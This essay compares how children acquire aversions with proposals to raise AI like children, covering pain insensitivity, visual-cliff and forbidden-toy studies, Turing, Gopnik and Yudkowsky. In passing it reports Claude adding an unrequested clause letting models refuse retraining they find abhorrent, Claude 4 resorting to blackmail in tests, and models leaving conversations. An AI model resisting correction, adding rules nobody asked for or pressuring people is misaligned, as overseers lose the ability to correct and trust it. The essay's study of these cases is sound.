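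The way researchers offer models a choice can considerably change what the models do. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models several ways to leave conversations based on real ones. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method of leaving. After correcting for likely overestimates, the researchers put the real range at 0.06% to 7%. If a model has a strong aversion to a conversation, whether it leaves should not depend so much on the method it is given.

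People who work with language models sometimes see signs of reluctance outside of tests. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make it seem natural for an AI to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. Models trained on the documents never consented to objectionable retraining. Lundqvist takes this as anecdotal evidence that Claude does worse at tasks it dislikes. When Lundqvist pressed it for an explanation, Claude said that its notes contained no reason and that it had most likely copied common wording.

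## How children acquire aversions

Research on children provides much better evidence that pain acts as a penalty than that children learn what to avoid from their own accidents. The usual account assumes both. In that account, a child learns much as the robot in the corridor does: she touches a stove, it hurts, and she keeps away from then on. A language model can also learn that stoves burn people, although it has no body to injure.

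### Children who feel no pain

Children with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, get no pain signal from an injury because the nerve cells that detect tissue damage don't work or never developed. People with pain asymbolia, by contrast, seem to feel pain without minding it.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three sisters from a Bedouin family in Israel, aged 15, 5 and 3. The girls had normal intelligence and could feel a light touch. They had scars from burns and cuts, and they had broken bones, lost toes, bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. Swelling revealed one girl's broken shoulder, and a limp revealed another's broken shin.

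The injuries can start as soon as a child has teeth. *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis* describes a girl of five and her two-year-old brother, who chewed their fingers and bit off the tips of their tongues. Their doctor suggested pulling out all their teeth, but their parents refused. Pulling the teeth would have been a constraint, since it would have stopped the biting without making the children any less willing to bite. (This form of the condition can also cause intellectual disability, so the lack of pain may not explain all of the injuries.)

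Instruction can replace some of what pain normally teaches. Cox and colleagues also examined a British girl who bit her fingers while teething at six months and showed no distress at the wounds. By age five she had stopped, after adults taught her and reasoned with her. She is only one child, and she might have given up the habit anyway once she finished teething. The sight of blood upset her, which may have given her another reason to stop.

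But instruction did not help her notice an injury. When she was four she broke a bone in her foot. Because it didn't hurt, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. Adults with the condition have the same difficulty. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) reports on five of them, aged 23 to 57, all with normal intelligence. All five had lost the ends of some fingers or toes after small wounds became infected. They could tell that a dish was spicy, but not that it was hot enough to burn them. The researchers describe a lifetime of "constant vigilance" and recommend that patients check their hands, feet and joints every day.

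Pain therefore makes a child want to avoid injuries and lets her notice when one is happening. If a child feels no pain, her parents can partly compensate by explaining what to avoid, but only regular inspection can make up for her not noticing injuries. How well people manage seems to vary. *Case Report* describes a woman of 37 whose burns, minor fractures and injuries to the tongue and eyes nearly all dated from childhood, whereas *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* notes that accumulated injuries help shorten the lives of affected children.

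### Heights

Children could learn to fear heights from a few painful falls, or the fear could be innate. Chicks and young goats refuse to step over a large drop even if they have never experienced one.

In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested babies on a "visual cliff", a table with a transparent top. A checked pattern lay directly beneath the surface on one half and far below it on the other, so the table seemed to end in a sheer drop. According to The Marginalian (2012), they tested 36 babies, with each baby's mother waiting on the far side. Of the 27 who left the centre, all crawled over the shallow side at least once, and only three went out over the deep side. But all of these babies could already crawl, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had become wary of drops before or after they started crawling.

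Joseph Campos and colleagues tested whether wariness of heights depends on age or on crawling experience by comparing babies of the same age. In a 1984 study of babies between seven and a half and eight and a half months old, 35% of those who had been crawling for about 11 days avoided the deep side of a visual cliff (a drop covered with glass), compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for about 41 days. In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), the group reported that babies who had moved around in a wheeled walker were also wary, and that a baby with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while he couldn't move about by himself.

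In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) review the research and find little or no relation between babies' falls and their avoidance of heights. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that crawlers learn to avoid heights by falling. They propose instead that crawling changes how babies keep their balance. As a baby moves forward, the floor and walls stream past at the edges of her vision, and she comes to rely on this flow to stay steady. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are far away and the flow almost disappears, which makes her feel unstable.

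To test this, researchers gave some babies who could not yet crawl a motorised cart they could drive. Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights* reports that the training lasted 15 days. The researchers then lowered each baby toward the deep and shallow sides of the cliff. Without needing to have fallen, the drivers showed a greater difference in heart rate between the two sides than babies without a cart. As the theory predicts, this effect appeared only to the extent that driving had also made them sway more when the walls of a small room moved around them.

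The psychologist Karen Adolph agrees that experience of moving matters but doubts that babies learn a fear of heights. If they did, they should avoid a dangerous drop in any position. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), she tested 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 centimetres deep, with no glass over it. The babies had been sitting up for 104 days on average but crawling for only 45. Each reached for toys across gaps of up to 90 centimetres, both while sitting and while crawling, and an experimenter caught those who fell.

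Adolph first found the widest gap each baby could usually manage, which averaged 26.6 centimetres when sitting and 10.1 when crawling. She then tried wider ones. When sitting, the babies refused risky gaps about as often as they would have fallen into them. They fell on 19% of the risky trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six of the babies judged gaps accurately when sitting but never refused one when crawling, even the widest, where Adolph describes them as crawling into thin air.

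The babies learned almost nothing from falling during the session. Whenever a baby fell on the first try at a given width, Adolph immediately repeated that width, and 88% of the time the baby tried again. The corridor robot would have lowered its estimate after a single fall. Most of the babies fussed a little when they fell, which suggests that they didn't find being caught fun. They also refused to reach while sitting, even with the same experimenter standing by, which suggests that they hadn't learned to count on being caught.

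Learning also starts over with each new way of moving. In an earlier study, Adolph followed babies who plunged headfirst down steep slopes when they began to crawl and became careful over the following weeks. When they began to walk, they walked straight down the slopes they had learned to avoid and took just as long to become careful again. Sitting, crawling, moving sideways along furniture and walking each have their own period of errors. Adolph told The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015) that if babies were afraid of heights, "you shouldn't see four different learning curves".

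According to Adolph, babies learn what their bodies can do in each posture. In *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, she, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argue that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that no compelling evidence shows that infants are afraid of heights. An experiment with toddlers on bridges supports part of this. According to the British Psychological Society, Kretch and Adolph found that toddlers decided whether to cross based on how likely they were to fall, and were no more careful above a deep drop than above a shallow one.

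A single, general fear doesn't easily explain the posture results. But knowledge of their crawling limits can't explain why the hearts of the babies with carts beat faster, because those babies couldn't crawl. A feeling of unsteadiness that depends on how the baby is moving might explain both sets of results, though that is a guess. In either case, a baby who refuses to cross a gap she could easily fall into must mind falling at least a little, but she takes weeks to learn where she would fall. She resembles the planner in the corridor example, which had its penalty from the start but still needed a map.

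### A mother's expression at the edge

Babies can also take cues from someone who knows more. In *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (1985), Sorce and colleagues put one-year-olds on a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres. They chose this height because babies in pilot tests had hesitated there and looked at their mothers. Each mother stood at the far side and held either a happy or a fearful expression without speaking. 74% of the babies crossed when their mothers looked happy, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

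The babies did not always follow the adult's expression. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version in which the drop was only a few centimetres. Nearly three-quarters of the babies never checked the adult's face, and those who did and saw fear crossed anyway.

*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) finds serious faults in this famous experiment. About 40% of the babies did not complete the test, possibly because a frozen face upset them. Of the 17 who saw a fearful face, 11 went over the edge onto the glass before turning back, so they would have fallen without it. A 30-centimetre drop is also not really borderline at that age, because the largest drop crawling one-year-olds can manage ranges from 6 to 23 centimetres, and they generally refuse a real drop of 30.

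Karasik and colleagues therefore tested 30 babies at a real drop, adjusted to each baby's ability, and let mothers encourage or discourage their babies with words and gestures as well as facial expressions. Experienced crawlers and walkers followed their mothers' advice mainly when the drop was close to the limit of their ability. One-year-olds who had just begun to walk followed it inconsistently, and only at the most extreme drops. The same happened in earlier work on slopes, where new walkers stepped onto an impossible 50-degree slope on 75% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on more than half when their mothers discouraged them.

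The basic finding of Sorce and colleagues has thus held up in a narrower form. A mother's signals can sway a baby who is unsure and has some experience of moving. But a baby who stops because her mother looks frightened may cross a minute later when her mother smiles, so the experiment doesn't show that the baby has acquired an aversion.

Better evidence for that comes from a 2002 experiment by Friederike Gerull and Ronald Rapee. They showed 30 toddlers a rubber snake and a rubber spider while the toddlers' mothers reacted badly to one and cheerfully to the other. Ten minutes later, when the mothers kept their faces neutral, the toddlers were still more fearful of the toy their mothers had reacted badly to. The same group later found the same effect with a rubber flower and a rubber mushroom, whereas the laboratory monkeys described earlier learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Ten minutes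 is a short time, however, and a mother's reactions at home presumably matter more because she repeats them.

### The forbidden toy

Many of the things children learn to avoid are bad only because an adult has forbidden them, unlike a steep drop, which is dangerous regardless. The adult can choose how severe a punishment to threaten. In a well-known pair of experiments, milder threats left stronger aversions, contrary to what one might expect.

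Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well ranked each child's preferences among five toys by asking the child to choose between every pair. He then put the child's second-favourite toy on a table and said he had to leave for a few minutes, and that the child could play with the other toys but not with that one. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby.

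The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so both deterred equally well. He then returned and had the child rank the toys again. Every child went through both threat conditions, about 45 days apart. Some weeks later, half of the children took part in a comparison in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy with him when he left.

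| Condition | Toy moved up | No change | Toy moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The severe threat kept the children away from the toy without making them like it any less. None of them ranked it lower afterward, even though a toy in second place can move down three places and up only one. Their liking changed in the same way as when there was no threat, with 64% ranking the toy higher in both cases.

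Aronson and Carlsmith explain this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting beliefs and will change one to relieve the discomfort. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone only because somebody might be annoyed has a weak reason for doing so, and can make sense of her behaviour by deciding that the toy is less attractive. A severe threat is reason enough to leave the toy alone, so she has no need to change her opinion of it. A rival explanation is that the severe threat made the toy seem more valuable. The comparison without a threat doesn't quite exclude this, since an experimenter who takes the toy with him may also seem to value it.

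The experiment provides little evidence about how long the change lasts. When the children returned after 45 days, five of the 11 who had begun with the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had begun with the severe one. With so few children, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman looked for a longer effect and measured what children did rather than what they said they liked. He forbade schoolboys to play with a very attractive toy robot, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the boys who had resisted were allowed to play with it. Most of those who had faced the severe threat did so, but only about a third of those who had faced the mild one did. When an adult stayed in the room during the original temptation,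 the severity of the threat made little difference later, presumably because a boy being watched needs no further reason to behave. BCcampus' *changing attitudes by changing behavior* cites Freedman as showing that the children's ratings of the toy stayed low, but the stronger result is that most of the mildly threatened boys left the robot alone when they were free to use it.

More recent work has made the explanation less secure. In a standard test of dissonance, called induced compliance, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, and those who feel free to refuse should change their minds the most. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a replication, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on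 Cognitive Dissonance*). Giving people more choice did not produce the predicted extra change. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the data and found an effect among people who said they had felt free to choose. However, that feeling was not randomly assigned, and people who already half agreed with the essay may have felt freer to write it.

The replication weakens the theory behind the toy experiments but doesn't refute their results, because it tested adults writing essays. The toy experiments used small groups of American children in the 1960s. It seems reasonable to accept that a severe threat can stop a child without changing what she wants, since Aronson and Carlsmith observed that directly. It is less certain that a mild threat reliably creates a lasting aversion. A mild threat must also be strong enough to keep the child from playing with the toy, because otherwise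 she has no restraint to explain.

### Explaining a rule and enforcing it

The experimenter never told the children what was wrong with playing with the toy, but parents often give reasons. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways that parents discipline children. In power assertion, the parent uses force, threats or the loss of privileges. In love withdrawal, the parent ignores the child or acts coldly. In induction, the parent explains why something is wrong, and especially how it affects other people. Hoffman wanted to know which of these leads to internalization, where a child follows a rule even when nobody is there to enforce it.

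In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein published a study of several hundred American children of about 12. They asked the children and their parents about discipline at home, and measured the children's moral development in several ways, such as how much guilt they gave a character who had done wrong in a story they had to finish. Middle-class children generally scored higher if their mothers used more induction and lower if their mothers used more power assertion, while love withdrawal had little relation to the scores. There were few clear relationships among working-class children, or for fathers of either class.

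Hoffman's theory depends on empathy. Even very young babies cry when they hear another baby cry, and Hoffman thought an explanation such as "you made him cry when you pushed him" turns this early distress into guilt by showing the child that she caused the other child's distress. A parent needs to apply some pressure, or the child won't stop to listen. Too much pressure makes her angry or afraid, and she then thinks about what will happen to her instead of about the boy she pushed. The most useful amount of pressure is therefore just enough to get the child to stop, which resembles the forbidden-toy result, although the mechanism is different.

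Nobody assigned children to parents at random, which weakens this evidence. A calm child may listen to explanations, so her parents keep giving them, while the parents of a defiant child may try reasons, fail and start shouting. Suppose that, among 100 calm and 100 defiant children, parents mostly explain rules to 80 of the calm children and 20 of the defiant ones, and use force with the rest. Suppose also that 70% of calm children and 30% of defiant ones develop a strong conscience, whatever their parents do. Of the 100 children who got explanations, 62 would then have a strong conscience (56 calm and 6 defiant), compared with 38 of the 100 whose parents used force. Explanations would look effective even though they had no effect.

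Hoffman answered this objection in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975). He argued that parents have far more power over children than children have over parents, so a trait that grows out of complying with parents is more likely to be a result of discipline than a cause of it. Parents do usually get their way, but a child can affect them without having power over them, because parents also adjust their discipline to what works. The argument also doesn't account for the genes parents share with their children. An impatient father may shout at his son and also pass on some of his impatience genetically.

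Adoption studies can separate some of these influences, because adoptive parents don't share the child's genes. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1998 that adopted children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to receive harsher parenting from their adoptive parents. The most likely reason is that the children inherited a tendency to behave in ways that provoked it. But this explained only a small part of the link between harsh parenting and bad behaviour, so the objection weakens Hoffman's case but doesn't refute it. In support of mild threats, Aronson and Carlsmith cite a finding that parents who punish aggression severely tend to have aggressive children. The same doubt applies to this finding, because aggressive children probably also get punished more.

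Temperament may also affect which method works. Grazyna Kochanska found in 1997 that gentle discipline of toddlers predicted a stronger conscience a few years later, but only in fearful children. In fearless children, a secure attachment to the mother was a better predictor, perhaps because a raised voice hardly frightens them and they need another reason to care what she thinks.

Experiments avoid the problem that children aren't randomly assigned to parents, but they study something much smaller than an upbringing. In the late 1960s, Ross Parke punished boys with a loud noise when they reached for certain toys, then observed them when they were left alone with the toys. Boys who had also heard a reason for the rule, such as that the toy might break, touched the toys less. The timing and loudness of the noise mattered a good deal when boys heard no reason, but much less when they heard one.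 This is good evidence that an explanation can strengthen a prohibition for a short time, but the evidence that years of explanation produce a conscience is still mostly correlational.

### Where each aversion comes from

The table groups these aversions by what contributes to them. Few come from a single source, and the usual example of a child learning from a burned hand fits only the first row well.

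| What the child avoids | Inborn signal | Own experience | Other people's signals | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biting her own fingers | Pain | Biting and getting hurt | Adults' correction | May have replaced pain for one girl |
| Dangerous drops | Mild upset at falling, and perhaps a feeling of unsteadiness | Weeks of moving in each posture; falls contribute little | A parent's face or voice, mainly at borderline drops | Plays no part in these studies |
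| A harmless object, such as a rubber flower | None known | Not needed | A mother's bad reaction, for at least ten minutes | Not needed |
| A forbidden toy | None | Having left it alone under a mild threat | The adult's expected annoyance | None given by Aronson and Carlsmith; helped in Parke's experiments |
| Hurting other people | Distress at another's crying, in Hoffman's theory | Seeing the harm she caused | A parent's disapproval | Goes with stronger guilt, but the cause is uncertain |

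## Where the comparison between children and machines holds and where it fails

Few of a child's aversions come from teaching alone, but teaching does have some effect on her, just as training has an effect on a machine. People who want to raise machines like children rely on that likeness. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Children get their values from their upbringing.
2. A machine that can learn also gets its values from what people give it to learn from.
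3. So a good upbringing would give a machine good values.

The first premise is an exaggeration, but the argument needs only the weaker premise that upbringing makes a real difference. Children are born with signals such as pain, and some writers conclude from twin and adoption studies that, abuse and neglect aside, personality depends much more on genes than on parents. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks nature versus nurture is the wrong framework altogether (Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, 2025).

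The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Children and machines can both respond to what people give them without responding in roughly the same way, just as sunlight changes both a green tomato and a photograph but ripens only the tomato. The argument needs a further premise, that the responses are roughly alike, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

### Turing's child machine

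The proposal to educate a machine like a child is as old as research on artificial intelligence. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

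Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared the machine's structure to heredity, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Unlike a parent, the experimenter therefore designs the learner as well as teaching it.

Turing described a teaching method close to reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. He noted that this doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

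Turing also saw that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can't convey more information than the number of those signals allows. His example is a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, where every "no" is a blow. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters including spaces. A pupil who considers the 26 letters and the space equally likely needs about 4.75 questions for each character (log₂ 27), or 157 for the line. If half of the answers are "no", learning the line takes about 78 blows.

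Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. The machine would learn to obey orders through rewards and punishments, and would then receive most of its information through the orders. In another version, the designer builds in a system of logic. If the machine accepts that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher tells it to do its homework, it starts automatically. This obedience comes from how the machine is built, which makes it unlike a child's.

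### The case for raising machines

Gopnik is the best-known current advocate of Turing's comparison, although her reasons differ from his. The alignment problem is how to ensure that an AI system's goals fit human goals. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik argues that people have always faced this problem with their children. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations, but also give children a protected period in which to experiment and develop new values for new circumstances.

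Gopnik thinks this deals with two weaknesses in the usual plan, which is to have machines work out what people want and help them get it. People often don't know what they want, or want incompatible things, as she did when she had to turn off the internet to finish her column. A truly intelligent system should also be able to notice that the world has changed and revise its goals. Gopnik adds that caring for someone differs from bargaining with them, because a parent's interests grow to include the child's, while each side in a bargain trades its interests against the other's.

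The column is more persuasive about what caregivers achieve than about how a machine could benefit from caregiving. Gopnik credits the achievement to abilities in both caregivers and children, including the ability to understand other minds, and a machine would need the abilities that children bring. Her idea of success also includes children who reject their parents' values. Most parents can accept that, but it is more worrying in a machine with a great deal of power.

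Gopnik appeared on the podcast Human Centered with the novelist Ted Chiang, whose novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about people who spend years raising digital creatures. One character reflects that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to acquire, because experience can't be compressed. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson takes up this idea and argues that general intelligence requires physical and social experience, not just statistics about text. She suggests that if people give an AI that experience and parent it well, they should perhaps trust it to make its own decisions. Stinson was writing about GPT-4, and later models have become much more capable without anything like a childhood, which counts against her claim about intelligence. An AI might still need an upbringing to develop good values.

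In *Raising AI*, a book for the general public, the computer scientist De Kai argues that people should think of AI as something they are raising rather than as an enemy to defend against. He sees the public as AI's parents because AI copies people as children copy their parents. He therefore urges readers to train the algorithms behind their news feeds by engaging with more varied material, and to organise as parents do at a school.

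One reply is that he has named the wrong parents. Children also copy their classmates and neighbours, but that doesn't make those people parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls her early surroundings and shapes her values before she goes out into the world. A user who clicks on more varied posts improves her own feed but has almost no effect on how the system treats anyone else. On this view, the researchers who design learning algorithms are more like evolution, the engineers who train a model are like its parents, and users are like the community a child later enters. The reply seems right about who has the power, but it doesn't refute the comparison itself.

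In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) address their proposal to those engineers. They object that developers first build a model's abilities and add values afterwards, which makes the values easy to remove. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns both together. A single "I" would narrate the text, and might say that it is reading *Moby Dick* today before the novel begins. The text would present facts as this narrator's experiences, such as a talk about forestry with a kind grandfather who also teaches stewardship. The narrator would also take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. The material would grow more complex, from definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. An existing model would rewrite the text in a setting where nobody is trying to mislead it.

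Aydin and colleagues offer no experiments and admit that their method may not be enough alone. Anthropic's finding that stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail gives some support to instilling values early, although the company added those stories after pretraining. Nothing comparable supports the first-person framing. A network that learns to predict a conversation between "I" and a grandfather gets the same kind of correction on both speakers' lines, so it isn't obvious that it would treat "I" as itself. A student model trained only on a teacher model's text may also pick up the teacher's faults along with its values.

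### The detached lever

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who works on the risks of AI, made the classic case against raising machines like children. He called the mistake the "detached lever fallacy", after a television story he half remembered. In the story, the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid asteroids. Their captain takes a lever from its bridge and installs it in his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing once detached from the machinery it controlled. People see the lever move but overlook the machinery because it is hidden and never changes.

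Yudkowsky thinks upbringing is a lever of this kind. His main argument is that a conditional response needs more built-in machinery than the same response without the condition. An animal that always grows thick fur needs genes for fur, while one that grows it only in cold weather also needs a way to sense cold and a connection between that sense and the genes. An observer who moves the animal somewhere cold and sees the fur appear may think the cold alone caused it, but a frog moved to the same place wouldn't grow fur, because it lacks the genes.

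If a child becomes kind because her parents treated her kindly, her brain must contain something that produces kindness and something that detects kind treatment and switches the kindness on. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution gave people a tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred because it was advantageous in human groups. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such tendency, so a loving childhood would not change its goal. Building a machine that is kind however people treat it would be easier than building one that becomes kind in response to kindness.

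He adds that even children don't simply absorb what is around them. Children who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of languages with little grammar turn it into a creole, a language with a full grammar. Soviet schools and propaganda failed to turn children into selfless workers. The creole is the better example, because Soviet life also gave people plenty of reasons to look out for themselves.

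A reader asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on its environment. Yudkowsky said it would, but in whatever way the programmers had arranged. Another reader pointed out that conditional responses don't always require extra machinery. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. A sufficiently general learner might likewise learn many conditional responses without separate machinery for each.

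Language models have borne out the second reader's point. Yudkowsky doubted that programmers would ever write the code that makes a slighted AI resent its makers. Nobody did, but models trained on human text show many human-like reactions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions distress in assistants when users badger them to behave unethically, and describes how Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude to make claims like that, but it does train Claude to be warm, so part of the resemblance is deliberate.

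*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by saying that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the characters already have conditional responses, because the pretraining text is full of people who get angry at insults and soften when somebody is kind to them. The paper gives the example of assistants that seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

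The detached lever argument is therefore partly right. Responding to kindness does require a mechanism, but a programmer doesn't have to write it, because a network can acquire something similar by learning to predict people who have it. The network acquires bad responses in the same way. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, the model had learned roughly the sort of rebellion that Yudkowsky thought nobody would bother to program.

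Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since replied that imitating a trait isn't the same as having it. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write, "An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn’t thereby become drunk." They also point out that ChatGPT seems to lead some mentally unwell people further into psychosis, which a caring person wouldn't do.

The example of the drunk works well for bodily states and feelings. It works less well for abilities, since a program that perfectly imitates someone doing long division is doing long division. Aversions, in the sense of standing dispositions, lie somewhere in between. An actor playing a teetotaller refuses every drink on stage but may drink after the show. If the performance never ended, and he refused because he understood what was in the glass, it would be hard to say what his aversion lacked apart from feeling.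 It therefore matters whether a model's performance ends. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which suggests that its performance sometimes does end. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will stay like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### What a child brings with her

Children who feel no pain show how much an ordinary upbringing relies on signals that parents don't provide. Inborn motives matter too. Most children play with other children because they want to.

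A machine may have no such motives, even in the same household. Suppose a family brings up a robot that learns only by predicting what its camera and microphone will pick up next. When the mother says "How are", the robot continues with "you doing, sweetheart?" If the designer adds an internal signal for a low battery, the robot learns to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help to predict what the family will do. The robot learns to predict when people will say they are hungry, but it has no reason to ask for a charge. A robot that ran a chess program instead might spend ten years in the house playing against itself and learn nothing about kindness.

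These examples refute the idea that good treatment would work on any machine that can learn, but they don't rule out that some machines could benefit from it. A designer could supply some of the missing signals, as LeCun proposes with his intrinsic cost, and language models have learned a version of the missing responses from text. In both cases, though, the result depends on something other than the upbringing.

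### Evolution or childhood

If a language model's starting point matters so much, it helps to know whether pretraining corresponds to childhood, when a person learns about the world, or to the evolution that prepared the child's brain.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas animals learn by doing things and seeing what happens. He sees no sign that infants learn by imitation, because they wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the correct movement. He regards formal schooling as an exception that comes later, and pointed out that squirrels learn without it. Patel objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so people must copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but said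 that imitation is a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction.

Sutton's claim needs qualifying for aversions, because the laboratory monkeys that came to fear snakes and the toddlers who grew wary of a rubber flower learned from another's reaction, not from their own trials. But they didn't get a correct action to copy, whereas a network gets one with every word in pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees with Sutton on this narrower point in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). Animals watch demonstrations, but nobody moves their limbs for them. The closest case he can think of is holding a child's hand to show her how to use a spoon.

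Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about how much animals learn. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner would. Karpathy thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest is fine adjustment of something evolution had already built. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on text from the internet instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution". He concludes that developers are making something more like ghosts than animals, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents.

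Patel raised the best objection to this in a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy*. The genome is far too small for evolution to pass on knowledge. It has about three billion letters, worth two bits each, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, which leaves about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. So evolution must pass on mostly a method for learning. Karpathy largely agreed. He replied that a network gains both knowledge and general ways of solving problems from pretraining, and that it might be better off with less of the knowledge.

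Patel's objection matters a good deal for aversions. Because of evolution, a child is born with the capacity for pain and perhaps a few fears, but she must learn what is dangerous. Pretraining gives a network detailed descriptions of dangers and of how people react to them, but no penalty of its own comparable to pain. A pretrained network is therefore a poor match for both a newborn, who lacks that knowledge, and a ten-year-old, who has it but also feels pain. This undermines any plan that relies on the model being at a particular stage of childhood. Early text may still have a lasting influence on a model's values, which developers can test separately.

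### Who chooses the reward

Parents choose some of a child's rewards, such as praise and pocket money, but they can't choose what hurts her. In the interview with Patel, Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary". He said the reward is winning in chess and may involve nuts for a squirrel. For animals in general, he said it is avoiding pain and getting pleasure, and he would add a reward for understanding the world better.

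A designer, unlike a parent, can therefore make cruelty unpleasant to the agent from the start, but she has to get the reward function right. Parents rely on a system that evolution tested over a very long time, and in most children that system includes some distress at the distress of others. A parent who handles a quarrel clumsily can still count on that distress. The designer of a new reward function has no such backup, and even the experts who wrote rewards for a small grid world usually made mistakes.

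Because of this difference, a designer needs more than good parenting skills and must also do the work that is already done for parents. The difference doesn't make machines harder to influence than children. The contrast is slightly weaker for language models. Karpathy points out that people are involved at every stage, from the original text to the tasks that engineers choose for reinforcement learning, so some human reactions get in without anyone specifying them.

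### Copies and second attempts

As Sutton notes, every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas an AI could start from what an earlier one learned. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects comparisons between evolution and AI training for a similar reason, which is that what a generation of animals learns during their lives is lost when they die.

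Copying also allows experiments that nobody could run on children. Hoffman's evidence was limited because nobody assigned the children to their parents at random. Researchers can give identical copies of a model different training sets and compare the results, and if the training goes badly, they can return to the saved copy and try another set. Developers can therefore have much better evidence than parents about what works.

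The drawback of copying a machine is that the copies share its faults. Suppose that an upbringing has a 1% chance of producing someone dangerous. Among 1,000 children whose chances are independent, about ten will be dangerous, and the other 990 can restrain them. With 1,000 copies of one machine that has the same 1% chance of being dangerous, the average number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. Societies' long experience of coping with a few dangerous people would be of little use if all the copies were dangerous.

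Sutton imagines an AI that sends out copies to study different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned. He warns that the new material could contain hidden goals and change the AI. Children also pick up unwelcome ideas from their friends, but they can't copy what their friends have learned directly into their own brains.

### How much experience, and of what kind

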